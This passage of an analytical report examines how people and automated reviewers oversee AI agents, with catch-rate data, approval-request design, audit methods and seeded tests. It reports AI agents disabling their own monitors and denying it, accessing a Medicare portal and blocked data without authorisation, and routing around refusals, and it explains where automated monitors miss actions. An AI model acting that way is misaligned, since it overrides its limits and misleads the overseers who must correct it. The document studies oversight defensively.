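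Developers did not have to reverse their changes more often. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects never lead to a reversal. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, so output may grow less elsewhere. Unlike a failing payment service, a pull request can also often wait a few hours.

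*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar gap in open-source projects run by 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes were about as likely to get one as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The fall in human review there seems to reflect a shortage of reviewers more than special trust in AI.

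An operator can estimate the review load before switching the agent on by counting the gated actions it would have requested during past incidents. If there are too many, the operator can automate harmless actions, merge duplicate requests, ask for one approval per plan where the steps are predictable, or put urgent requests first. Each shortens the queue without giving the engineer less time to read a request.

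### One alert from start to finish

The shop with the failing payments set some of its agent's permissions months before the alert. The agent may read anything about the payment service. When card payments fail, it may accept orders of up to $200 for at most 45 minutes and charge the cards later. It must ask before changing a server's version or switching processors, and it cannot delete anything.

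The alert reaches the agent at 3:20. The agent starts accepting small orders without payment, which is safe enough whether the new version or the card processor is at fault. The repair can then wait until 4:05. After ten minutes of reading, the agent still can't tell which is at fault, and each would need a different repair. It plans to put the old version back on one server and see whether payments there recover. It expects the trial to take ten minutes and a full repair five, so the request has a deadline of 3:50.

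The first engineer doesn't answer, so at 3:37 the system calls a second one. She opens the request at 3:40 and phones the card processor, which the agent can't do. The processor confirms that its responses are slow but doesn't know whether it is rejecting valid payments. She now has little more information about the cause than the agent has, but she can decide whether one server may run without the security fix for 15 minutes. At 3:46 she approves the change to pay-07. If she hadn't answered, the request would have expired at 3:50, and customers would have seen payment errors again from 4:05.

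The gateway checks that pay-07 still runs version 4.2 and that payments are still failing, then lets the command through. Over the next ten minutes, the server handles 60 payments without a failure. If the old version made no difference, the chance of this would be $0.92^{60}$, or about 0.7%. After two minutes and 12 payments, the chance would have been 37%, so an engineer who stopped the trial then would have learned little. The other 19 servers still fail on 8% of payments, which rules out that the processor has recovered.

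The approval for pay-07 doesn't cover the other servers, so the agent sends a new request to roll them back in small groups and stop if failures rise. The engineer compares the two sets of payments herself and approves the request at 3:58, accepting the loss of the security fix until the developers can correct version 4.2. The last server is back on the old version at 4:03. If pay-07 had kept failing, the agent would have needed a separate approval to switch processors.

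In the morning, a colleague reviews the orders that the shop accepted without payment. Some customers had tried again and paid, so the colleague cancels their unpaid duplicates before the shop charges any cards.

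## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

The engineer in the payment example phoned the card processor and compared the servers' results before she approved the full rollback. The fourth premise of the argument for waiting depends on reviewers generally looking this closely and making better decisions when they do. The most direct test of this premise is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. Most measurements come from people who write code with AI agents, because these agents already send their users dozens of approval requests.

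### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier calculations comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was a seeded test, a harmless imitation that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose.

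The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or about 14%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's commands in place of a person. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Whether an on-call engineer would do as badly is much less certain. The testers' own systems were not at risk, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a study environment could break. Coding prompts also interrupt other work, whereas an engineer woken for one repair may have only one request to read. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a restart looks exactly the same whether the cause is a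 leak, which makes it the right action, or a surge, which makes it the wrong one. Engineers could therefore do worse than the testers on an ambiguous signal, even if they tried harder.

Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer, and it published these results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers weren't reading or were reluctant to refuse. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop to 5%, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may make up more of the late results.

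Anthropic also compared the two reviewers command by command. Its figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Putting a tester behind auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers mostly caught what auto mode had already caught.

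### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as serious as an action such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

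These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often sessions are flagged. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have the higher rate across all sessions, even though it has the lower rate among flagged ones. Users also choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

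Even in sessions with manual approval, a harmful command may run without a person seeing it first. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore come from these rules and not from someone misreading a prompt.

### What auto mode misses

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. Auto mode let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone had flagged it later. Because the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed and includes some that people had already caught, the 17% is not directly comparable with the 86% that the testers missed.

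In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the shared history of the code. Operations agents could make the same mistake. An engineer who tells an agent to get prod-api healthy again hasn't agreed to a restart of the database behind it.

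Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, partly because catching more dangerous actions usually means blocking more harmless ones. The first of auto mode's two stages is a quick filter, which missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. An operator whose agent can change a payment database might prefer the quick filter's setting, because a miss could destroy the data, while a false alarm only requires a retry or a phone call.

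The reviewer has improved since March. After Anthropic's changes, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so neither figure applies to ordinary mistakes. Anthropic also describes an agent in its own operations that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

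Outside researchers found a far lower catch rate when they tested whether auto mode stops actions that go beyond what the user has already agreed to. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) replayed 50 sessions containing 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which exceeded that agreement. Auto mode stopped six of the 291, or 2.1%, while the researchers' own system, ConLeash, detected 278. The researchers don't regard this as a defect, because they say auto mode judges whether a command is risky in itself and allows most operations on local files, including a deletion in one of the sessions. The 89% and the 2.1% therefore measure the same product against two definitions of what it should stop. An operator who wants to hold an agent to one approved repair needs a check on whether each action stays within that approval.

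An automated reviewer can also be too strict. In tests reported in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), one reviewer, running on Qwen3.5-27B, blocked every forbidden effect but refused some permitted requests in each run. During an outage, refusing a good repair also does harm, so an operator has to measure both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

### Reviewers that never see the evidence

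Auto mode has a more basic limit with ambiguous signals, because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving, and it removes tool output because an attacker could plant instructions there. During the memory alert, auto mode would receive the command to restart prod-api, but neither the memory reading nor the number of incoming requests. If the engineer had authorised restarts, auto mode could not tell a leak from a surge.

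The value of adding a person depends on how many wrong repairs the automated reviewer already stops. In the payment example, a wrong repair costs $500,000 and a person's review costs $4,550, including the delay. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous and the repair has a 75% chance of being right. If the automated reviewer stopped 89% of wrong repairs, the expected loss would be $13,750 per repair, and a person's review would be worth its cost only if the person caught at least about a third of the wrong repairs that the automated reviewer missed. If the automated reviewer couldn't detect a wrong diagnosis at all, the expected loss would be $125,000, and the review would be worth its cost even if the person caught just 4% of wrong repairs. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor its March evaluation measured how often people or automated reviewers catch a wrong diagnosis.

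More evidence can help an automated reviewer too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives its reviewer a report on what a command does in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage the real system. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced the program's source code with a comment. In another, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both because they were exactly what the user had requested, but the reviewer with the report blocked them. It typically took 3.2 seconds to decide, a delay that would cost the payment service about $16. These are two selected cases, though, and a sandbox can't easily show how a restart will affect thousands of customers using the service at the time.

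### Why people stop looking

Psychologists began to study this kind of lapse in the 1940s, after radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more jumps. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to industrial control rooms. She noted that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation for its rare failures, which people do badly. She also predicted that operators would get out of practice, a problem that later affected the pilots of Air France flight 447.

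People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, because it nearly always is.

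An automated reviewer can increase the share of dangerous requests among those a person sees. Suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. If a person reviews them all, one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If auto mode checks them first, at the error rates from March, and the person sees only what it blocks, the person gets about 48 requests and roughly one in six is dangerous, which is often enough to make close attention worthwhile. But the person never sees the one or two dangerous actions that auto mode misses.

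People also trust automated advice too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't point out. For example, approving a restart during a surge would be an error of commission, while overlooking a second fault because the agent reported only one would be an error of omission.

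In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from several fields, including aviation and medicine, of people trusting automation too much or failing to check it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both mistakes by how people divide their attention. People failed to check mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

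In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers about coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show why, though heavy users of agents may hear about more incidents. Still, it gives an operator little reason to expect that a warning, or a generally careful engineer, will be enough to ensure that actions are closely reviewed.

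### Approval requests that people can judge

Reviewers also approve bad actions because the request doesn't contain what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

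Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better approval request helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

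Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of every step in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but described the combined effect in one statement, linked to the supporting steps.

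| Design | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 |
| Instruction and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 |

Reviewers with the better designs refused more requests of both kinds, so they may only have become more cautious. The last column, calculated here from the two refusal rates, checks for this with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

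$$d' = z(\text{unsafe refused}) - z(\text{harmless refused})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who refused requests at random would score zero, however often they refused. The score rises with each design, which suggests the extra information helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The difference between the last two designs could easily be due to chance, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge.

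Even with the poorest design, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they had no other work to do and saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In live operations, where perhaps one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused 14% of harmless requests would refuse about 140 of them for every dangerous request received. Reviewers would soon refuse fewer requests, so they would probably catch fewer dangerous ones. The designs may still rank in the same order, but an operator shouldn't expect a 76% catch rate.

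Volunteers still missed some violations with the best design. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the stated effect, the same number as with the log. The stated effect also has to be correct. The program that worked out the effects detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer who relied on its statement could miss the rest.

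Hossain and colleagues want to keep human approval and organise it around the consequences of each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly proposes that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Amazon's objection to routine approval

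Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks repetition itself makes human reviewers worse. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports an interview he gave to The Register in June 2026. He compares reviewers to emergency room nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after weeks of false alarms. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

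Amazon instead uses fixed guardrails that prohibit destructive actions, a cap on each agent's permissions, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine combines these with what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed the agent is responsible for any outage it causes.

He objects to people approving actions at a high pace, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, but he is not asking companies to remove people altogether. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that Amazon would keep human approval for moments when it is absolutely necessary. The dispute is therefore mostly about which moments require it. An ambiguous alert on a payment service seems to be one, since such alerts are rare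 and mistakes are expensive. Guardrails against destructive actions would not prevent a mistaken restart, because a restart is an ordinary, permitted repair, and accountability would not prevent it either.

Brandwine also says that an agent refused permission looks for another way to reach the same goal, and that explaining the refusal works much better. He gives no figures for this. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had a similar experience. After several refusals, the agent carried on by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

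Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a move to security led by AI and overseen by people. IBM prefers to hold people accountable at every stage rather than place a person at a checkpoint, which it says can amount to "liability laundering". In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners describe billions of alerts a day and call automation essential for handling them.

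Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, accepts Brandwine's account of human attention but points out that Amazon sells agent services, which customers can use far more if nobody has to approve each action. Amazon's own practice is more cautious than Brandwine's remarks might suggest. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI help after the faults in its online shop. AWS still recommends that its customers have a person approve a pull request before code reaches a protected branch.

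The one fault that Amazon did connect with an AI tool supports both sides. Amazon says an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which is the kind of error of commission Brandwine would expect. But Amazon responded by asking a second, more experienced person to check, presumably because it thought that person would notice such an error.

Some executives want people more closely involved in the work. In IT Brew's *AI observability needs humans in the loop in order to excel*, Kamal Hathi of the monitoring company Splunk calls human control "super important", and Anthony Moisant of the jobs site Indeed warns of "massive failures" without oversight, but neither offers measurements. A critic at Last Week in AWS worries about accountability in practice and accuses Amazon of defending the reputation of its AI tools more energetically than that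 of its engineers. This concern is similar to Elish's warning about operators who take the blame for a system.

### Studies of on-call engineers

The experiments so far involved testers and volunteers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) instead studied eight on-call engineers at Amazon over 17 weeks and 232 tickets. The engineers made all the decisions, but an agent read each new ticket, searched the team's written procedures and logs, and posted a first assessment, usually within 36 seconds. After the engineers resolved the ticket, the agent suggested improvements to the procedures.

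The engineers liked the system, but the study can't show whether they checked its work. It measured how long tickets stayed open and how often engineers updated the procedures, but not how often the agent was wrong or how often an engineer noticed. It also had no comparison group. The average time to resolve an automatic alert fell from 12.9 days in the third week to under a day in the eighth, then varied between about one and nine days during the second half of the study.

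Bilal and colleagues, whose searches extended to 28 August 2026, found no study devoted mainly to how people work with an operations agent over a long period. In existing studies, engineers are asked whether a diagnosis seems correct or readable, which doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong one after six months of right ones. Bilal and colleagues also suggest that inexperienced engineers may gain most from an agent's guidance but be least able to spot a plausible mistake. If so, a company that gives night shifts to junior staff because the agent will help them would have its weakest reviewers on duty when a check matters most.

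### Judgement under time pressure

One objection to the fourth premise is that it requires human judgement where that judgement is likely to be weakest. An engineer woken at 3:47 a.m. has doubtful evidence, a failing service and little time, and reads the agent's explanation first. Knight Capital's staff were under similar pressure when they removed the working code from seven servers.

The objection is right about reviewers who have only the agent's evidence. Suppose that evidence gives a 75% chance of a leak, and that restarting is better than waiting at those odds. An engineer who reads every line and reasons perfectly will approve every restart, including the quarter that are wrong.

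The engineer has to contribute something the agent lacks, such as the knowledge that a sale starts at four o'clock, which makes a surge more likely. If the engineer can use such knowledge to identify half of all surges, and never mistakes a leak for a surge, they will catch half of the wrong restarts. The operator should therefore know what a person could add before sending them a case.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people are less likely to accept AI advice uncritically if they have to decide before they see it. An operations agent could send the engineer the measurements and possible explanations first, and reveal its preferred repair only after the engineer has chosen one. This takes perhaps a few minutes longer than pressing Approve, so it suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than routine restarts. When there isn't time for it, the operator has to rely on protective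 actions prepared in advance.

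## How to detect that nobody is checking

A company can have an approval gate, an engineer on call and a file of approvals even though nobody checks what its agent does. An unchecked decision is a consequential execution decision that no person checked before it took effect or while someone could still undo it. Decisions can go unchecked in five ways, and each needs its own test.

| How the decision went unchecked | Test |
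|---|---|
| No approval exists | Look for an approval for every change in the system's own logs |
| The requester or another program approved it | Trace the request and the approval back to two different people |
| A standing permission covered it | Run last month's changes through today's rules |
| Someone approved it without looking | Compare approval times with reading times, and send seeded tests |
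| Someone looked but could not refuse | Find out whether refused actions happened anyway |

### Matching changes to approvals

A search for unchecked actions has to start from the changes made to live systems, not from the record of approvals. An action that bypassed the approval gate never produced a request, so an auditor who reviews every approval may still find nothing wrong. Azure, AWS and Kubernetes can themselves log the commands that make these changes.

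For each consequential change, a program looks for an approval of the same command on the same target, given before the change and not yet expired. Suppose an online shop's systems recorded 400 restarts, version changes and deletions last month. The program finds approvals for 352 of them. Standing permissions covered another 30, and engineers made 12 by hand. Somebody has to explain each of the remaining six. Some will be harmless, since a clock that runs two minutes slow can make an approval seem to come after the change. But an agent may have made one of them using a token it found in a file, as happened at PocketOS.

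The PocketOS agent used a token that Crane had created, so if the log had listed only the token's owner, the deletion would have appeared to be his. The match is reliable only if every agent has its own identity and can't use anyone else's. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. A company that keeps these records for compliance already has most of what it needs for the match.

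The agent's own report can't replace the logs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one OpenAI agent removed its monitor while copying code in October, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. A system that an agent changes should therefore send its log somewhere the agent can't write, and an alert should go off if a busy server suddenly stops recording.

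A matching approval may still come from the engineer who launched the agent, or from another program. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. Another AI model, assigned to check the task, marked some of the answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. A log that recorded only that a check had taken place would not have shown that the reviewer was an AI model, so the log should record who or what did the review and whether it was a person.

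### The Medicare portal

Matching is much less useful when done months later. On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the company only learned of it in August.

The OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal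 program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June. Information Age reports that it happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

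OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August, while TechRadar mentions both July and mid-August.) OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and used an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours after it arrived.

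The agent was doing internal research rather than repairing a service, but it acted on a live server without a person's approval. OpenAI had records of the intrusion for nearly eight weeks without knowing what they contained. Nobody can read billions of runs, so a program has to search them first, and someone has to specify what it looks for. A daily search for commands that changed anything on an outside server might have found the test file within a day.

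OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that an alarm now goes off during tests if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. Staff can then stop the training, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon said the alarm let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. These are the company's own claims, and one quick notification is weak evidence that the alarms catch most cases.

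Services Australia also missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay and reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had detected nothing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two other incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

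In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator.

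A reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and the email, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI knew. The parliamentary inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, which might help shorten the longer delay, provided the experts can search the logs themselves.

### Standing permissions

A change made under a standing permission can pass the match even if nobody has thought about that kind of action for a year. Many programmers use such permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

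Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows `python` lets the agent run any Python program, which can delete files as a shell command can. Anthropic reports that 43% of users have rules of this kind and another 5% have rules that allow any command. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in practice removed the approval step.

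Broad permissions are often reasonable on a programmer's own machine, and the figures don't cover how many operations teams grant them on live services. But the share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and a company that reviewed its permissions once a year could easily miss that growth.

An operator can test whether people still check the agent's changes by running last month's changes through the current rules and counting how many the agent could have made without asking. If the rules would have let through 30 of 400 changes, an engineer can read all 30. If they would have let through 300, most changes no longer need approval, even though the settings page still shows approval as switched on. The count should list deletions separately, because one deletion can matter more than a hundred restarts. It should also use the settings of each incident response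 plan, not only the agent's general setting.

AWS notes that with a standing permission, a person exercises judgement when granting the permission rather than when the action happens. An auditor should therefore ask whether the person who wrote the rule knew what it would allow, which nobody could have known for a rule that allows every Python program.

### Approval times

Approval times can show whether an engineer had time to read the requests. The sample request in the card-payment example has about 90 words, which takes about 23 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. Checking any of the evidence takes longer. If an engineer approved 40 of 50 such requests within ten seconds of opening them, most of those approvals were made without a check.

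Response time has to be measured from when the engineer opens the request. If the log records only the notification and the answer, an engineer who sleeps through the alert for 12 minutes and then approves at once can seem to have spent 12 minutes on the review. Even when measured correctly, a long response time doesn't show that the engineer read the request, because they may have been doing something else. A few very short times can also be innocent, for instance when the engineer has been following the incident on another screen.

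A better sign is whether the reviewer opened the evidence. AWS advises operators to store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and to make them available where the reviewer approves or refuses. An operator who does this can also record which evidence each reviewer opened. If an engineer approved 200 restarts for high memory use without looking at the number of incoming requests, they could not have told a memory leak from a surge in traffic, unless they checked that number elsewhere.

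### Cigna's claim denials

Sometimes the workload alone shows that nobody can have checked. Many American states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. A program flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

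One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Anyone with the monthly totals could have calculated this, and Cigna had them because it sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have required about 76 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

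These decisions could not safely be signed in batches, unlike restarts of identical servers, because whether a patient needs a test can depend on facts that were in the patient's file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which former Cigna doctors said represented denials.

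Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed and had to go to an outside reviewer, who decided seven months after his $350 blood test that it had been necessary. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the denials were right. Operators who judge an agent by customers' complaints have the same problem, because most people who find a website slow leave without complaining.

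Two members of Cigna's health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have since sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse Cigna of breaking the state's rules by failing to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. Their complaint gives the same 1.2-second average as ProPublica, in very similar wording, so the figure probably isn't a separate measurement.

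### What an approval rate can show

An operator may be tempted to look only at how often reviewers say yes. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are bad, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $f$ the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

$$(1-b)(1-f) + b(1-c)$$

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. All the reviewers in this table would do the same:

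| Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused | Share of good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 97% |
| Any share | 3% | 3% | 97% |

To tell the perfect reviewer in the top row from the one in the bottom row, who refuses requests at random, the operator needs to know how many requests were bad. Suppose reviewers approved 970 of 1,000 requests and refused 30. An experienced engineer with plenty of time re-examines all the refusals and finds that 24 were bad requests. The engineer also re-examines a random fifth of the approvals, 194 in all, and finds eight bad ones, which suggests about 40 among all 970 approvals. The reviewers caught 24 of about 64 bad requests, or roughly 38%. The engineer should not know how each action turned out, because a restart that made things worse looks foolish afterwards even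 if it was a sensible choice at the time.

Comparing reviewers takes less work. If a rota assigns requests more or less at random, colleagues should refuse similar shares. Suppose four of five engineers each refuse about six of 200 requests and the fifth refuses none. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests would approve 200 in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the fifth engineer may work nights and receive different requests, so the operator should compare similar ones before drawing conclusions. The comparison also doesn't help if all five have stopped reading the requests.

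### Seeded tests

Airports have measured attention directly for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, X-ray software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was not real, or that they missed it. Security agencies also send undercover staff through checkpoints with mock weapons. In one American series of these tests, reported in 2015, screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts.

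Airport security tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens, and tests the whole checkpoint by sending someone through with a mock weapon. An operator of an AI agent can run both kinds of test. The operator can plant a request that should be refused among the real ones to see whether the reviewer refuses it, and can send a forbidden command from the agent's account against an empty test volume to see whether the gate works at all.

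Anthropic's experiment swapped the text of a real prompt. On a live service, the engineer's answer would then apply to a command they had never seen, so the gateway should instead send the test as an extra request and discard it whatever the answer.

An engineer who answers a test should learn immediately that it was one, before they wake a colleague or move traffic away from a healthy server. Nobody should send tests during a serious incident. The invented fault also has to stay out of the incident history, or an agent may later retrieve it as a real precedent.

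A test request to delete the main database will identify a reviewer who approves without reading, but it won't show whether someone who does read can handle an ambiguous signal. To test that, the operator can replay an old alert where a restart turned out to be wrong, with the request count one click away. The tests should also include old alerts where a restart was right, since otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

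Even a few tests can settle a good deal. If a reviewer misses all of $n$ tests, then with 95% confidence the catch rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The limit is about 26% for ten tests and about 45.1% for five. In the payment example, a 15-minute wait was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 45.5% of wrong repairs. Five misses in a row are therefore enough to conclude that the gate loses money, provided the tests are about as hard to judge as real mistakes.

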